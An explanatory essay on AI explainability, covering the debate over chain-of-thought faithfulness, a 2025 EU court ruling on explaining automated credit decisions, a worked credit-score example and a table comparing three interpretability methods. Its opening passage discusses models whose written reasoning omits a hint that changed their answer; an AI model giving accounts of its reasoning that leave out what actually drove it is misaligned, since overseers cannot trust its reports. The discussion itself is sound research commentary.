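The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that reading chains of thought has striking advantages over other interpretability techniques, and that the published evidence doesn't justify ignoring them. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that classify a chain of thought as unfaithful whenever it fails to mention a hint that changed the answer. They argue that a model does many calculations in parallel, so any account of them in words has to leave things out.

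This is a fair objection to dismissing the whole text, but a less convincing defence of leaving out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and they recommend additional tests, such as corrupting the text and measuring the effect.

Built-in explanations may also help people less than their supporters expect, even when the explanations are completely faithful. Stan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 3,800 participants, in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, probably because they had too much information to take in.

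### What European law asks for

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. Another Austrian court then asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

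In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The data-protection site datenschutz-notizen adds that abstract explanations and general principles aren't enough either.

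Suppose a company starts each applicant at 620 points, subtracts 40 for each credit card and 60 for each late payment, and accepts anyone with at least 500. An applicant with two cards and one late payment scores 480, so the company refuses. It could give any of these explanations:

- "Our decision complied with the rule against lending to people under 18." This is true, but the applicant is an adult, so the rule would have allowed either decision.
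- "We refuse people with two or more cards." A surrogate might produce this rule, and it fits this applicant. But someone with two cards and no late payments would score 540 and get the contract.
- "With one card fewer, you would have been accepted." This is true, because the score would have been 520.

The first is a compliance record, and it fails to meet the standard because it doesn't identify the data that mattered. Such a record could do so only if a rule had decided the outcome, for example by overriding a good score. The rule would then be part of the procedure actually applied, and a log of the output before and after the correction would show what the rule changed.

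The second and third are both post-inference explanations, but only the third is correct. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that software can find such counterfactuals for any type of model. Anyone with access to the model can easily check them by entering the altered data. But one counterfactual leaves a lot out. The third explanation doesn't mention late payments, although this applicant would also have succeeded without the late payment. A better explanation would list both kinds of data, state that each lowers the score, and give the threshold. In the Austrian case, it would also have to explain how a good credit score led to a refusal.

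A reconstruction can therefore meet the standard if it is accurate, understandable and complete enough to challenge. Guo and colleagues go too far when they call any approximate explanation that obscures the true decision boundary "legally insufficient", and they cite no law for this. Some simplification is unavoidable because the Court rejected the bare algorithm as an explanation. But an explanation that is merely plausible is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied". Leonelli cites Edwards and Veale's 2017 argument that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require faithfulness, which is less true of the GDPR after this ruling.

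Customers can rarely check for themselves whether an explanation is accurate. The ruling helps a little, because a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A regulator with access to the model could also run it on altered data and compare the results with the explanation.

### Three questions for any method

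The names of the methods are unreliable guides, so it is safer to ask about the account itself:

- When does the account appear?
- Does changing it change the prediction?
- What did the researchers measure?

The table applies these questions to a network trained with the semantic loss, to eXpath, which finds paths in knowledge graphs, and to Steerling-8B.

| | Semantic loss | eXpath | Steerling-8B |
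|---|---|---|---|
| The account | "The output satisfies the rule" | A set of facts and the rules that link them | Contributions from named concepts |
| When it appears | After the prediction | After the prediction | During the prediction |
| Does changing it change the prediction? | No | No, but deleting the facts and retraining can | Yes |
| What the researchers measured | Accuracy and how often outputs obey the rule | How far the right answer falls in the ranking after retraining | Benchmark scores, how well the model predicts concepts, and how much of the output passes through them |

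The semantic loss is a rule-guided method that uses a rule to influence the network's weights during training. A program produces the explanation only after the prediction, by checking whether the output satisfies the rule, so this report does not affect the prediction. Deleting the report or changing "satisfied" to "violated" would leave the network's answer the same.
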